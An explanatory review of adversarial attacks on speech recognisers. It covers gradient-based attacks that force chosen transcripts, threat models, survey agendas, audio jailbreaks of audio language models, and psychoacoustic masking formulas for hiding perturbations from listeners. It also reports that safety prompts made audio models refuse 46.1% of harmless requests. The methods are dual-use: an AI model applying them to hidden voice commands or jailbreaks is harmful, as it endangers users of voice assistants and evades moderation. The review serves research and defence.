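# Realistic adversarial attacks on speech recognition and robust acoustic models: the research agenda

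## What is an adversarial attack on speech recognition?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns speech into text. People use it for dictation, video captions, phone call transcripts and spoken commands to voice assistants. An adversarial attack on ASR is a deliberate change to a recording that makes the software transcribe the wrong words while a person still hears the original ones. The altered recording is called an adversarial example, and the change is called the perturbation.

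The harm from an attack depends on what the transcript controls. *The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren et al., 2020) gives the example of music with a hidden command that makes a home assistant unlock a door or carry out a bank transaction. An attacker may also just want to prevent accurate transcription, without needing the transcript to contain particular words. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi et al., 2026) points out that speech that software cannot transcribe evades content moderation, keyword search and audit logs. Research on these attacks aims to develop attacks that work under realistic conditions and recognisers that stay accurate even when the attacker knows the defence.

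### From sound to transcript

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, uses 16,000 measurements, or samples, per second. In a 16-bit recording, each sample is a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. Ten seconds of speech is therefore a list of 160,000 numbers. The attacker changes this list, which is written x.

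A single audio sample carries almost no information about words, so most recognisers summarise the samples first. Whisper, described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), takes a 25-millisecond window (400 samples) every 10 milliseconds. A Fourier transform computes how much energy each window has at each frequency. Filters then pool these energies into 80 channels on the mel scale, which has finer resolution at low frequencies than at high ones, much like human hearing. Taking logarithms imitates how perceived loudness grows more slowly than physical intensity. The result is a log-Mel spectrogram with 100 frames per second and 80 numbers per frame. Different waveforms can produce nearly the same spectrogram, so what the model receives already differs from what a person hears.

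The acoustic model maps these frames to units of speech. In the classical design, reviewed in *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023), it was one of several components. It scored phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, using a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences that allows for fast and slow talkers. A pronunciation lexicon spelled out words as phonemes, a language model scored sequences of words, and a search combined all three. Engineers trained the acoustic, pronunciation and language models separately and curated the lexicon by hand, a drawback that *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017) singles out. End-to-end systems replace these components with one neural network that learns to turn audio into text, so the acoustic model is the whole network.

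wav2vec 2.0 is one such system. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, skip the spectrogram and let the network read the raw waveform, from which its first layers compute one vector about every 20 milliseconds. A Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, then relates the vectors to one another across the recording. Training starts on speech without transcripts: the network has to pick out the true content of masked stretches from a set of decoys. Only afterwards does it learn to spell. With 53,000 hours of untranscribed speech and just ten minutes of transcribed speech, plus a language model to help with decoding, it got about one word in twenty wrong on clean audiobook recordings.

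For the spelling it uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which matters here because the first attack able to force any chosen phrase exploited it. A CTC model gives every frame a probability for each character and for a special blank. To turn a row of frame labels into text, the software merges repeated labels and then deletes the blanks. Ten frames labelled s – – e e – e e – – become "see"; without the blank between the two runs of e they would become "se". Many rows of labels, or alignments, lead to the same text, so the probability of a transcript C is a sum over all of them:

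P(C | x) = Σ_A Π_t P(a_t | x)

where A runs over the alignments that reduce to C and a_t is the label that A gives to frame t. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of this probability.

Decoding means finding the most probable transcript. Greedy decoding takes the most probable label in each frame, which is fast but sometimes wrong. Suppose a recording has two frames, and in each the blank has probability 0.6 and the letter "a" has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding picks two blanks and returns an empty transcript, which has probability 0.36. But three alignments spell "a", and together they have probability 0.64. Beam search avoids many such mistakes by keeping several candidate transcripts. It can also add the score of a separate language model, which *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb et al., 2025) describes as common for CTC systems.

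Whisper instead uses an encoder to process the spectrogram and a decoder to write the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the audio and the text so far. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. The decoder is in effect a language model that also takes audio as input, which affects how Whisper fails.

Both designs are still used. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a public ranking that covered 86 systems in March 2026. About 32% of the open models reused Whisper's encoder or architecture, and 19% of the systems used self-supervised encoders like that of wav2vec 2.0. The most accurate systems combined an encoder with a Transformer decoder, often a full language model. CTC is still used where speed matters. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (Kingsbury,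 Saon and colleagues, 2026) describes a CTC-only network with 470 million parameters that was the fastest entry on the leaderboard on 4 September 2026.

### The attacker's problem

Let f be the recogniser, δ the perturbation and t the transcript the attacker wants. A loss function ℓ measures how far the recogniser's output is from a given text. A targeted attack, which forces a chosen transcript, solves

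minimise over δ: ℓ(f(x + δ), t) + c · ‖δ‖

The first term pulls the output towards t. The second penalises the size of the change, and the constant c sets the exchange rate between them. An untargeted attack, which settles for any wrong transcript, turns the loss around. It takes the correct transcript y and makes the recogniser as bad at it as possible, usually under a fixed limit ε on the change to any one sample:

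maximise over δ: ℓ(f(x + δ), y), with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every sample i

Neural networks make both problems tractable for the same reason that they are easy to train. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how to change each parameter to lower the loss, and then updates the parameters while the recordings stay fixed. An attacker uses gradients to change the recording instead, while the parameters stay fixed.

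Projected gradient descent is the standard way to do this under a fixed limit. In the untargeted case it starts from δ = 0 and repeats four steps:

1. Run the recogniser on x + δ and compute the loss against the correct transcript.
2. Work backwards through the network, and through the spectrogram if there is one, to get the gradient g_i of the loss for every sample.
3. Keep only the sign of each g_i and move that sample by a small step α in that direction.
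4. Cut back any δ_i that has gone beyond ε or −ε. This is the projection.

Each step is δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε). For a targeted attack, the loss is computed against t and the plus becomes a minus. Nafez and colleagues run 50 steps, add momentum from earlier gradients, and halve α whenever the loss has stalled for ten steps.

The attack ignores the size of the gradient because the change to each sample is limited. For small changes, the loss rises by about Σ g_i δ_i, where g_i is the gradient at sample i and δ_i is the change to that sample. If no δ_i may exceed ε in size, the sum is largest when every δ_i has size ε and the same sign as g_i, and it then equals ε · Σ |g_i|. Ten seconds of audio contains 160,000 samples, so a great many tiny contributions all raise the loss. The approximation holds only close to the current recording, so the attack takes many small steps instead of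 one large one.

This also separates an adversarial perturbation from noise, whose contributions mostly cancel. Nafez and colleagues tested a version of Whisper they had fine-tuned on Polish. Its error rate was 9.6% on clean recordings and 12.9% with babble noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels. A perturbation with at most about a sixteenth of the noise's power raised the error rate to 86.7%, even though they had computed it on the public model theirs was based on.

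### Carlini and Wagner, 2018

*Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced the first targeted attack that could alter an existing recording so that a speech recogniser transcribed it as any chosen phrase. Earlier work had synthesised new sounds that recognisers transcribed as commands. Another earlier attack, Houdini, altered existing recordings, but it could make recognisers output only phrases that sounded like the original.

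They attacked Mozilla's open-source version of DeepSpeech, an end-to-end CTC recogniser. They would have liked to minimise the perturbation δ while requiring the transcript to equal the target t exactly. That requirement is either met or not, which provides no useful gradient, so they used the CTC loss ℓ instead. They also capped the perturbation's loudest sample, which tended to make the optimiser oscillate around a solution without settling. To fix this, they started with a generous cap τ, minimised |δ|² + c · ℓ under it, lowered τ after each success, and stopped when they could no longer find a solution.

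The test used 100 recordings from the Common Voice collection, with ten wrong target phrases each. An attack counted as successful only if every character matched the target, and all of them succeeded. The perturbation's peak was on average 31 decibels below the peak of the speech, or about 2.8% of its amplitude. In 95% of cases it was between 15 and 45 decibels below, so the loudest perturbations in that range reached nearly a fifth of the speech's peak. Each extra character in the target phrase made the perturbation about 0.1 decibels louder. Generating one adversarial example took roughly an hour on a single graphics card of the time.

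A better loss function reduced the average distortion to −38 decibels. The CTC loss keeps making every character more certain, even those already transcribed correctly, while the new loss stops once a character is the most likely one in its frame. The new examples were guaranteed to work only against greedy decoding; beam search often returned something close to the target but not identical. Other variants made DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech (at −20 decibels), transcribe speech as silence, and output 50 characters per second, one for each frame it processes.

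The 100% success rate applies only to attacks in which the attacker has full access to the model and the audio reaches it as an unaltered digital file. Carlini and Wagner also called the perturbations nearly inaudible, but they did not run a listening test. A year later, Qin, Carlini and colleagues wrote in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) that people could easily identify the perturbations in existing targeted attacks, and that these attacks failed when played through a loudspeaker.

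### Measuring errors and perturbations

Word error rate (WER) is the usual measure of a recogniser's mistakes. It counts the fewest substitutions S, deletions D and insertions I that separate the output from the correct transcript, and divides by the number of words N in the correct transcript:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a recogniser transcribes the ten-word command "lock the front door and turn off the kitchen light" as "unlock the door and turn off the kitchen light now". It has substituted "unlock" for "lock", deleted "front" and inserted "now", so the WER is 3/10, or 30%. The three errors count equally, although only the substitution would leave the door unlocked. WER therefore suits untargeted attacks, which are judged by how much of the transcript remains correct, better than targeted ones, whose success may depend on a single word. For targeted attacks, researchers also count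 how often the output matches the target.

In March 2026, the best system on Srivastav and colleagues' leaderboard had an average word error rate (WER) of 5.42% on short English recordings, and Whisper Large v3 averaged 7.44%. Evaluators calculate these figures after removing differences in punctuation, capitalization and number format. Radford and colleagues found that this clean-up cut the WER by as much as half on some datasets, so results from studies with different clean-up rules are not directly comparable.

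WER can exceed 100% because the number of insertions has no upper limit. If a model outputs eight unrelated words in place of three, that counts as 3 substitutions and 5 insertions, a WER of 267%. Under the attack of Nafez and colleagues, the medium-sized Whisper model's WER on Arabic rose from 38.4% on clean audio to 164.2%. They attribute this to its decoder, which loops or writes fluent text from learned language patterns once the audio no longer guides it. In their example, a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late was transcribed as a subtitle credit and thanks for watching. A reader couldn't tell from that transcript that anything had gone wrong. CTC models don't produce this kind of text, and their errors stay close to the damaged sound, mostly as lost, altered or broken-up words.

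The size of a perturbation is usually a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the speech relative to the power of the perturbation, in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(P_speech / P_perturbation)

A higher figure means a quieter perturbation. Nafez and colleagues require at least 27 decibels, so the speech must have about 500 times the power of the perturbation. They enforce this sample by sample. Power is the mean of the squared samples, and its square root is the root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude, a measure of the typical size of a sample. The limit on each sample is therefore

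ε = √(P_speech / 10^(27/10)) = RMS × 10^(−27/20) ≈ 0.045 × RMS

If the speech has an RMS amplitude of 1,000 on the 16-bit scale, the attack may not change any sample by more than about 45. If every sample changes by the full limit, the SNR is exactly 27 decibels. Otherwise it is higher.

Carlini and Wagner calculate decibels differently, comparing the perturbation's peak with the recording's peak. For a recording whose loudest sample is ten times its RMS amplitude, the 2026 limit would be −47 on their scale, far stricter than their average of −31. Neither number measures how audible the perturbation is. In *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) caution that SNR measures how much a signal has changed, not what people perceive, which also depends on masking, where one sound covers another. Even at 27 decibels,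 the perturbation may be faintly audible as a hiss in the pauses between words.

### Threat models

An attack's success rate means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The scheme of Abdullah and colleagues covers most of the important choices in defining one.

An attack can be targeted, aiming for a transcript the attacker chose, or untargeted, aiming for any wrong transcript. Carlini and Wagner considered untargeted attacks mostly uninteresting because a misspelled word doesn't help an attacker. That was reasonable for small errors, but it is less so now that an attack can ruin a whole transcript. Untargeted attacks are also harder to defend against, because a model that outputs the right transcript under every permitted perturbation can't output the one the attacker chose.

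Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker can see its parameters and gradients, a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and a black-box attacker has no access to the parameters or gradients. In the most restricted case, the attacker cannot even examine the system's output, as when a caller only suspects that software is transcribing the call.

Queries are recordings that the attacker submits to the system to observe its output. An attacker without access to the model's gradients can use queries instead, but commercial services charge for them and may notice a large number of them. The attacker learns more if the service returns the probabilities behind a transcript rather than only the transcript. An attacker who can't query the system has to rely on transfer, which occurs when an adversarial example made for one model also works on another.

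The medium is the route from attacker to model. Over-the-line attacks deliver a digital file, while over-the-air attacks go through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone, each of which distorts the sound. Telephone networks and MP3 compression discard part of the signal. Chen and colleagues also distinguish specific perturbations, which are made for a single recording, from universal ones, which work on any recording.

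| Choice | Carlini and Wagner | Nafez and colleagues, basic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Targeted | Untargeted |
| Knowledge of the attacked model | White-box | Black-box, but white-box for the public model it descends from |
| Queries to the attacked model | Up to 5,000 optimisation steps | None |
| Medium | Digital file | Digital file |
| Perturbation | Specific to each recording | Specific to each recording |

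Some attacks on voice systems are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, because they do not preserve an original message for the listener. Ultrasonic commands exploit the microphone and are inaudible to people, and garbled commands sound like noise.

Speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking, shares its early stages with speech recognition but has no decoding step. The network outputs one probability for each known speaker, so the attacker has to change a single label instead of a sequence of words.

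## What do the surveys ask researchers to do next?

Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack needed full access to the model and had to be delivered as a digital file. Later researchers tried to build attacks without these advantages, and several surveys have reviewed the results and listed what is still missing. Surveys from 2020 and 2021 mainly cover speech recognition. More recent ones cover voice authentication and audio language models, which take sound as input and answer or act on it.

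### The first two surveys

Both early surveys are systematisations of knowledge, computer security papers that sort existing research into a common scheme to show where the gaps are. Abdullah and colleagues sorted 18 attacks on speech and speaker recognition, twelve of which left the recording sounding clean to a person. Of those twelve, eight needed full access to the model and three had worked through the air. Only one had worked over a telephone network, and it could not force a chosen transcript.

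Companies keep the models behind voice assistants secret, so white-box attacks pose little threat to them. Abdullah and colleagues therefore want researchers to defend first against attacks that already work without access to the model. Their two examples, from earlier papers led by Abdullah, exploit the fixed signal processing that many systems apply before the neural network. After this processing, some recordings that sound different to people are nearly identical. Such attacks need at most about 15 queries and a few seconds, while attacks that use queries to estimate gradients can need hundreds of thousands for one recording.

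An attacker can target any stage of a recogniser, from the noise filter to the decoder, so the surveys recommend a separate defence for each stage. They also call for defences against attacks over the telephone, having found no such defences. They ask for research on poisoning too, in which an attacker plants recordings in the training data to make the model misbehave later. In 2020 they reported no known poisoning attacks on speech systems.

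They were also dissatisfied with the existing measures of how audible a perturbation is. Some researchers had borrowed the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, from image research, but a perturbation can have a small L2 norm and still sound jarring. Quality scores for telephone lines measure faults such as jitter and lost packets, which these attacks don't cause. Listening tests are better, but the published ones had not accounted for background noise or for listeners' age, first language, hearing range and equipment. Abdullah and colleagues suggest building a measure from models of hearing, which can calculate how far one sound masks another.

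A year later, Chen and colleagues compared speech recognition with image recognition, where research on attacks began earlier. Adversarial images are weaker when printed because printers cannot reproduce every colour. Loudspeakers have similar trouble reproducing the sharp spikes that gradient methods often leave in a waveform, but nobody had studied the effect systematically. Chen and colleagues also wanted tests in cars and streets. Most over-the-air experiments had taken place in rooms or offices, where noise and echoes vary little. Attackers had often prepared their audio using room impulse responses, which describe how a room echoes a single click, and these may not work for a car or an open street.

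Other requests concern how to compute a perturbation. Researchers had used at least five loss functions, including the CTC loss, without comparing them thoroughly, although the choice may affect both how well an attack works and whether it transfers. Another open question was whether an attacker needs to change the whole recording. Changing a few pixels is sometimes enough to fool an image classifier, and one method finds those pixels by calculating how every input affects every output. This requires 7,840 values for a small classifier of handwritten digits with 784 pixels and 10 outputs, but about 69 million for one second of audio with 8,000 samples in a speech model with 8,629 outputs. The method therefore has to use much less computation before it is practical for speech.

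### Voice authentication and audio language models

Voice authentication checks whether a speaker is the person they claim to be, for example before a bank transfer. Some systems add a separate anti-spoofing detector to reject replayed or synthetic speech. In *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025) conclude that researchers have mostly tested attacks in ideal conditions. They ask for tests with noise, compression, spontaneous conversation and different devices, and for work in languages other than English. They also want attacks that work in the physical world and need fewer queries. Finally, they ask researchers to agree on definitions of white-box, grey-box and black-box attacks, because inconsistent definitions make results hard to compare.

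For defence, they recommend training the detectors on perturbed speech and using active measures such as prompting the speaker for a random phrase. An attacker who does not know the phrase cannot easily prepare a perturbation in advance.

Attackers can also try to jailbreak audio language models, using inputs that make a model comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) cover models that process audio and video. They ask for attack perturbations that work on different kinds of model, attack methods that need fewer queries, and defences that stop more than one type of attack and rarely reject harmless audio. Defences also need to be fast, because in a live conversation a large model uses most of the available time to produce its answer, which leaves little for checking the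 input.

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call for a more radical change of method in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*. They list more than 60 benchmarks for these models, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, but a fixed set of questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune a model to it. They propose testing with automated attackers that adapt to the model, for instance by adding noise or switching languages. These tests would produce a curve showing how many turns of conversation it takes before the model fails. They also ask for ways to read a model's internal state, so that a developer could detect uncertainty or conflict before the model answers.

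Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, ask researchers to report an attack's success rate together with the computing time and number of queries the attack needs. They say results for a defence should include the delay the defence adds and the share of harmless requests it refuses.

| Survey | Attacks and test conditions | Defences | Measurement |
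|---|---|---|---|
| Abdullah and colleagues, 2020 | Black-box attacks; new weaknesses at every stage; poisoning | One for each stage of the recogniser; telephone attacks | Audibility, using models of hearing |
| Chen and colleagues, 2021 | Loudspeaker errors; cars and streets; better loss functions | Distillation and gradient masking, once training is cheaper | Human perception of perturbations |
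| Kamel and colleagues, 2025 | Realistic noise and devices; other languages; fewer queries | Adversarial training of detectors; random prompts | Shared threat models |
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | Attacks that work across models; fewer queries | Fast, general defences; protection from jailbreaks | False alarms |
| Luo and colleagues, 2026 | Automated attackers that adapt | Several layers of protection | Turns until failure; internal warning signs |
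| Feng and colleagues, 2026 | Comparison under the same conditions | Defences that leave harmless requests alone | Cost, delay and wrongly refused requests |

Researchers have acted on some of the early requests. Only three of the twelve clean-sounding attacks from 2020 worked without any access to the model. Five years later, nine of the sixteen speech recognition attacks in Wen and colleagues' main table of adversarial attacks were black-box. Both tables include only a selection of attacks, so the comparison is rough. Abdullah and colleagues knew of no poisoning attacks on audio models in 2020, but there is now a large literature on them. Researchers have made slower progress on physical realism, and Kamel and colleagues still describe tests under realistic conditions as uncommon.

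### Where the authors disagree

The sharpest dispute is about whether adversarial examples transfer between speech recognisers. Abdullah and colleagues concluded that gradient-based examples almost never do, even between two copies of a model trained in the same way. Chen and colleagues rejected this after some of their own examples worked on a commercial service, though with loud perturbations. Keeping a model secret protects it from this kind of attack if examples don't transfer, but if they do, every weakness in a public model may also be a weakness in a closed one.

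Abdullah and colleagues allowed one exception, that examples might transfer from a public model to one that a company has fine-tuned from it. This exception has become important because many open models are built on Whisper, and the attack by Nafez and colleagues on a Polish version of Whisper relied on this relationship. It is therefore more useful to ask how closely two models must be related for an attack to transfer than to ask whether attacks transfer at all.

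Opinions also differ on adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples as well as clean speech. Abdullah and colleagues argue that it does not suit speech because it can lower accuracy on ordinary recordings, which customers would notice, and may not help against attacks on the signal processing. If a malicious recording and a legitimate one produce nearly the same features, the network cannot learn to treat them differently, and training it to do so may only reduce its accuracy on both. Chen and colleagues have similar reservations, while Kamel and colleagues call adversarial training necessary for anti-spoofing detectors.

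The argument about identical features holds for garbled commands, but not for adversarial examples in the usual sense, which have to change the transcript of a recording. If the network produces a different transcript, it must have received different features, and training can use the difference. Experiments are needed to measure the loss of accuracy, which may differ between a recogniser that transcribes whole sentences and a detector that only accepts or rejects a voice.

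Chen and colleagues also recommend studying two defences from image recognition that they had not seen anyone try on speech. The first is defensive distillation, in which developers train a network on the probabilities that an earlier network outputs instead of on the correct labels. The second, which they call gradient masking, penalises variation in the output during training, so that a small change to the input is less likely to change the result. The term usually covers any defence that deprives attackers of useful gradients, and it has a poor reputation because a model with useless gradients can still make the same mistakes. The penalty that Chen and colleagues describe could make a model more robust as well as harder to attack with gradients. It is worth testing, provided that the attackers know about it.

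### How much evidence supports the requests

Feng and colleagues have the best evidence for their request, because they measured the problem themselves. They tried five kinds of jailbreak on ten open audio language models, using 100 harmful requests, and checked how the models handled 100 harmless ones. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 24.5% of the time on average. A filter that screened the audio first reduced this to 16.5%, and a system prompt with safety instructions reduced it to 6.4%. The system prompt stopped more attacks than the filter, but it also made the models refuse more harmless requests. They refused 46.1% with the system prompt, compared with 30.7% with the filter and 17.1% without a defence. The filter also did less against the most successful attack than its average suggests, lowering the success rate only from 45.8% to 44.1%.

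Luo and colleagues also cite evidence that fixed tests can mislead. In one study of multiple-choice tests, reordering the answers altered accuracy by up to 24% and changed the ranking of the models. This supports their complaint about current benchmarks, but it doesn't show that automated attackers would give more reliable results. An attacker that adapts may behave differently on each run, so two laboratories could get different scores for the same model.

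Some requests include a standard that a defence has to meet. Several proposed defences try to tell a live voice from a loudspeaker, which would stop many attacks through the air. Abdullah and colleagues calculated the distance at which such a defence has to work. An average American room measures about 11 by 16 feet, so an attacker's loudspeaker could be nearly 20 feet (6 metres) from the device. One such defence had a reported range of 6 centimetres, and another had a reported range of 5 metres.

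The general case for physical tests is strong, but the details have less support. Qin and colleagues found that attacks that work as digital files can fail when played through a loudspeaker, so digital tests are not enough. Chen and colleagues singled out loudspeaker errors, cars and streets, but nobody had measured whether these are serious or minor obstacles for attackers. Their suggestion to change only part of a recording rests on an analogy with images.

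The evidence behind the request for work in other languages is mixed. Kamel and colleagues write that attacks on voice authentication work much less well outside English, but that there is very little research on this. For speech recognition, newer results suggest the opposite. The untargeted attack by Nafez and colleagues severely damaged Whisper's transcripts in Polish and Arabic. Testing only in English could therefore make a recogniser look safer than it is for most of the world's speakers.

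A reported gap can also be out of date or overstated. In 2025 Wen and colleagues wrote that no defences against jailbreaks existed for audio-visual models and called this an urgent problem. A year later, Feng and colleagues described about a dozen defences for audio language models, including one from 2024 that adds random noise to the input. Their evidence suggests that the harder problem is finding a defence people would accept in daily use.

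Many requests lack evidence because few people have worked on audio. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) compiles details of 65 studies of language models that take more than one kind of input. Of these studies, 58 involved images or video and nine involved audio. The count leaves out preprints and ordinary speech recognisers, so it understates the research on audio attacks. But it shows how far researchers have had to base their beliefs about audio language models on work on images.

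### Why publish better attacks?

Defenders need realistic attacks to test their defences, because a defence is of little use if it stops only attacks that would fail outside the laboratory anyway. Realistic tests can also show that a danger is smaller than it looked. An attack that needs hundreds of thousands of paid queries, for example, may not justify an expensive defence, especially one that also makes the recogniser less accurate for everyone.

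Some attackers are doing nothing wrong. Abdullah and colleagues consider, among other attackers, a caller trying to evade software that transcribes phone calls for mass surveillance. That caller could be a criminal or a journalist protecting a source. Wen and colleagues describe VoiceBlock, which alters a person's speech in real time so that software cannot identify the speaker but the voice sounds the same to people. Research that makes perturbations quieter and more reliable also improves this kind of protection.

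The objection to publishing an attack is that it helps anyone who wants to use it. Luo and colleagues accept that even a survey can make attacks more accessible. They say they describe attacks only in enough detail to compare them and assess the risk, and they urge researchers who find a weakness to disclose it responsibly, which normally means telling the developer before the public. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge the risk of misuse, but argue that users need a warning about inconspicuous noises and background music. This is a weak reason to publish, because such attacks are designed so that listeners don't notice them, and developers can do much more with the information than users can.

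Sceptics have a better argument in the surveys' reports that defences lag behind attacks. If research on attacks reliably led to defences, the gap should have begun to close. In 2020 Abdullah and colleagues listed 18 attacks and five defences. In 2025 Kamel and colleagues found that defences lagged significantly, and in 2026 Luo and colleagues called the defences for audio language models rudimentary and largely reactive. Disclosure is also less effective here than in ordinary software, where a developer can usually fix a bug with an update. Nobody has a comparable fix for a neural network's sensitivity to perturbations, and people who have downloaded an open model can keep using the vulnerable version.

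There is little sign so far, however, that these publications have led to crime. The frauds that Kamel and colleagues cite as proof of a real threat include the theft of €220,000 through a British energy executive in 2019 and of $25 million from the engineering firm Arup in 2024. In both cases the criminals used AI-generated imitations to deceive people, not perturbations to deceive software. This weakens both the objection to publishing and the claim that defences against perturbations are urgent.

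When Chen and colleagues challenged the finding that attacks don't transfer, they published their adversarial recordings so that others could check the result. That was useful for settling a scientific dispute, but a recording that makes a device open a door works for anyone who plays it. Publishing figures on success, cost and test conditions gives defenders most of what they need and is less useful to an attacker.

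The hardest requests to justify are those for stronger attacks that aren't meant to improve defences. Kamel and colleagues write that future poisoning attacks should need few resources and be able to change in response to defences. Chen and colleagues suggest exploiting the information that software loses when it lowers a recording's sampling rate, which they call "a powerful new approach for unnoticeable audio attacks". Researchers could study the same weakness to improve defences, by testing which methods of lowering the sampling rate are hardest to exploit.

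## How can a perturbation be hidden from listeners, and how is that tested?

Attackers began using models of hearing to work out where a perturbation would go unheard two years before Abdullah and colleagues called, in 2020, for a measure of audibility based on such models. Other attackers accept that people will hear the change and try to make it pass for ordinary speech, music or echo. Only tests with listeners can show whether either kind of attack is hidden.

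### Why a small change can be audible

A limit on the change to each audio sample treats every moment and frequency alike. Qin and colleagues point out that attacks under such a limit tend to spread a small perturbation evenly across the whole recording. People hear noise much better at some moments and frequencies than at others, so a hiss that is inaudible under a loud vowel is noticeable in the pause after it.

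How audible a perturbation is also depends on its frequency. The formula that Qin and colleagues use for the quietest audible sound puts the threshold at 23 decibels for a 100 Hz tone and −5 decibels for a 3,300 Hz tone, so the low tone needs about 600 times as much power to be heard. Two perturbations with the same largest sample can therefore differ greatly in how audible they are.

The choice of distortion measure can also make a perturbation look quieter than it sounds. In *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, Vadillo and Santana scored five altered recordings with the standard measure and a stricter one. The first recording scored −48 decibels on the standard measure and −25 on the stricter one, and the gap for the other four was 17 to 19 decibels. The stricter measure agreed better with what listeners noticed. The pair also found that how easily people hear the same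 kind of perturbation depends on how loud the original recording is.

### Frequency masking

A loud sound can make a quieter one at a nearby frequency inaudible, an effect called frequency masking. *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) also describes temporal masking, in which a loud sound hides a quieter one that follows it within a few hundred milliseconds. A loud sound also masks sounds just before it, but more weakly. MP3 compression saves space by discarding sound that masking would hide. An attacker can add sound where masking will hide it.

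A perturbation hidden in sound that people can't hear can still affect a recogniser, because recognisers use some of that sound. Eisenhofer and colleagues removed the inaudible parts of clean recordings and gave the result to Kaldi, an open-source recogniser. Its word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74%, so it had been relying on some of what was removed.

Qin and colleagues calculate the masking threshold, the level below which an added sound is inaudible, in four steps:

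1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples and compute the level of each frequency in decibels. Shift the scale so that the loudest frequency in the window is at 96 decibels.
2. Find the maskers. These are peaks that are loud enough to hear in silence and are the strongest sound within half a Bark on either side. The Bark scale divides the range of hearing into 24 bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones.
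3. For each masker, calculate how loud another sound would have to be at every other frequency for a person to hear it.
4. Add these thresholds to the threshold in silence, as powers rather than decibels. The result is θ(k), the masking threshold at frequency k.

For step 3, let P be the masker's level and z_m its position on the Bark scale. The threshold at position z is

T(z) = P − 6.025 − 0.275 · z_m + S · (z − z_m)

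The slope S is 27 decibels per Bark below the masker. Above the masker it is −27 + 0.37 · max(P − 40, 0), so the threshold falls more gently when the masker is loud.

The attacker then adds a penalty for every part of the perturbation that rises above the threshold. With p(k) as the perturbation's level at frequency k and t as the target transcript, the loss for one window is

ℓ(f(x + δ), t) + α · (1/1,025) · Σ_k max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

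The first term is the usual loss for the recogniser's output. The sum covers the 1,025 frequencies in a window, and α sets how heavily audibility is penalised. A component below its threshold adds nothing to the sum, even if it is only just below.

Suppose a window contains a single tone at 1,000 Hz (8.5 Bark), whose level is 96 decibels by definition. The attacker adds two tones of 60 decibels each, at 1,200 Hz (9.7 Bark) and 800 Hz (7.1 Bark). The threshold at 1,200 Hz is 96 − 8.4 − 6.28 × 1.19, or about 80 decibels, so the original tone masks the added one. At 800 Hz it is 96 − 8.4 − 27 × 1.37, or about 51 decibels, so the added tone is 9 decibels too loud. Both added tones are 200 Hz from the original, but a loud sound masks higher frequencies much better than lower ones. The penalty is 0 for the 1,200 Hz tone and 9.3/1,025, or about 0.009, for the 800 Hz tone.

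The attacker can now lower the 800 Hz tone to 50 decibels and raise the 1,200 Hz tone to 80. This gives the perturbation about 50 times as much power and drops the SNR from 33 to 16 decibels. But the penalty is zero, and if the model of hearing is right, nobody can hear the perturbation.

Qin and colleagues treat all maskers as pure tones. Noisy sounds mask more strongly, so the model underestimates how much perturbation such sounds can hide. It can also overestimate how much can be hidden. The threshold in silence depends on the actual loudness of the sound, which the attacker doesn't know because the listener controls the volume. A window also lasts 128 milliseconds at 16,000 samples per second, long enough to contain both the end of a pause and the start of a word. The loud word raises the threshold for the whole window, so the perturbation may be audible during the pause.

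### The masking attacks of 2018 and 2019

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) were the first to use a model of hearing to hide a target transcript in other audio. They had full access to the system they attacked, Kaldi, which combines a neural acoustic model with a hidden Markov model. They took their hearing thresholds from MP3 compression. At each time and frequency, they multiplied the gradient by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrank as the perturbation approached the threshold. A setting λ controlled how many decibels the perturbation could rise above the threshold.

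Hiding the perturbation made the attack much harder. Without thresholds, 500 optimisation steps gave a word error rate of 1.43%, measured against the attacker's target. With thresholds and λ at 20 decibels, the rate rose to 64.29%. Schönherr and colleagues reduced it to 36.43% by timing the target text to fit the original sound, which also made the perturbation less audible. The attack worked best when the hidden text had no more than about four speech sounds per second.

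The highest reported success rate, 98%, comes from 100 attempts on speech with up to 5,000 steps and λ at 40 decibels, which let the perturbation exceed the calculated threshold by a wide margin. With λ at zero, nine of 100 attempts on music failed. An attack could therefore succeed with a concealed perturbation, but the highest success rate came from a setting that allowed less concealment.

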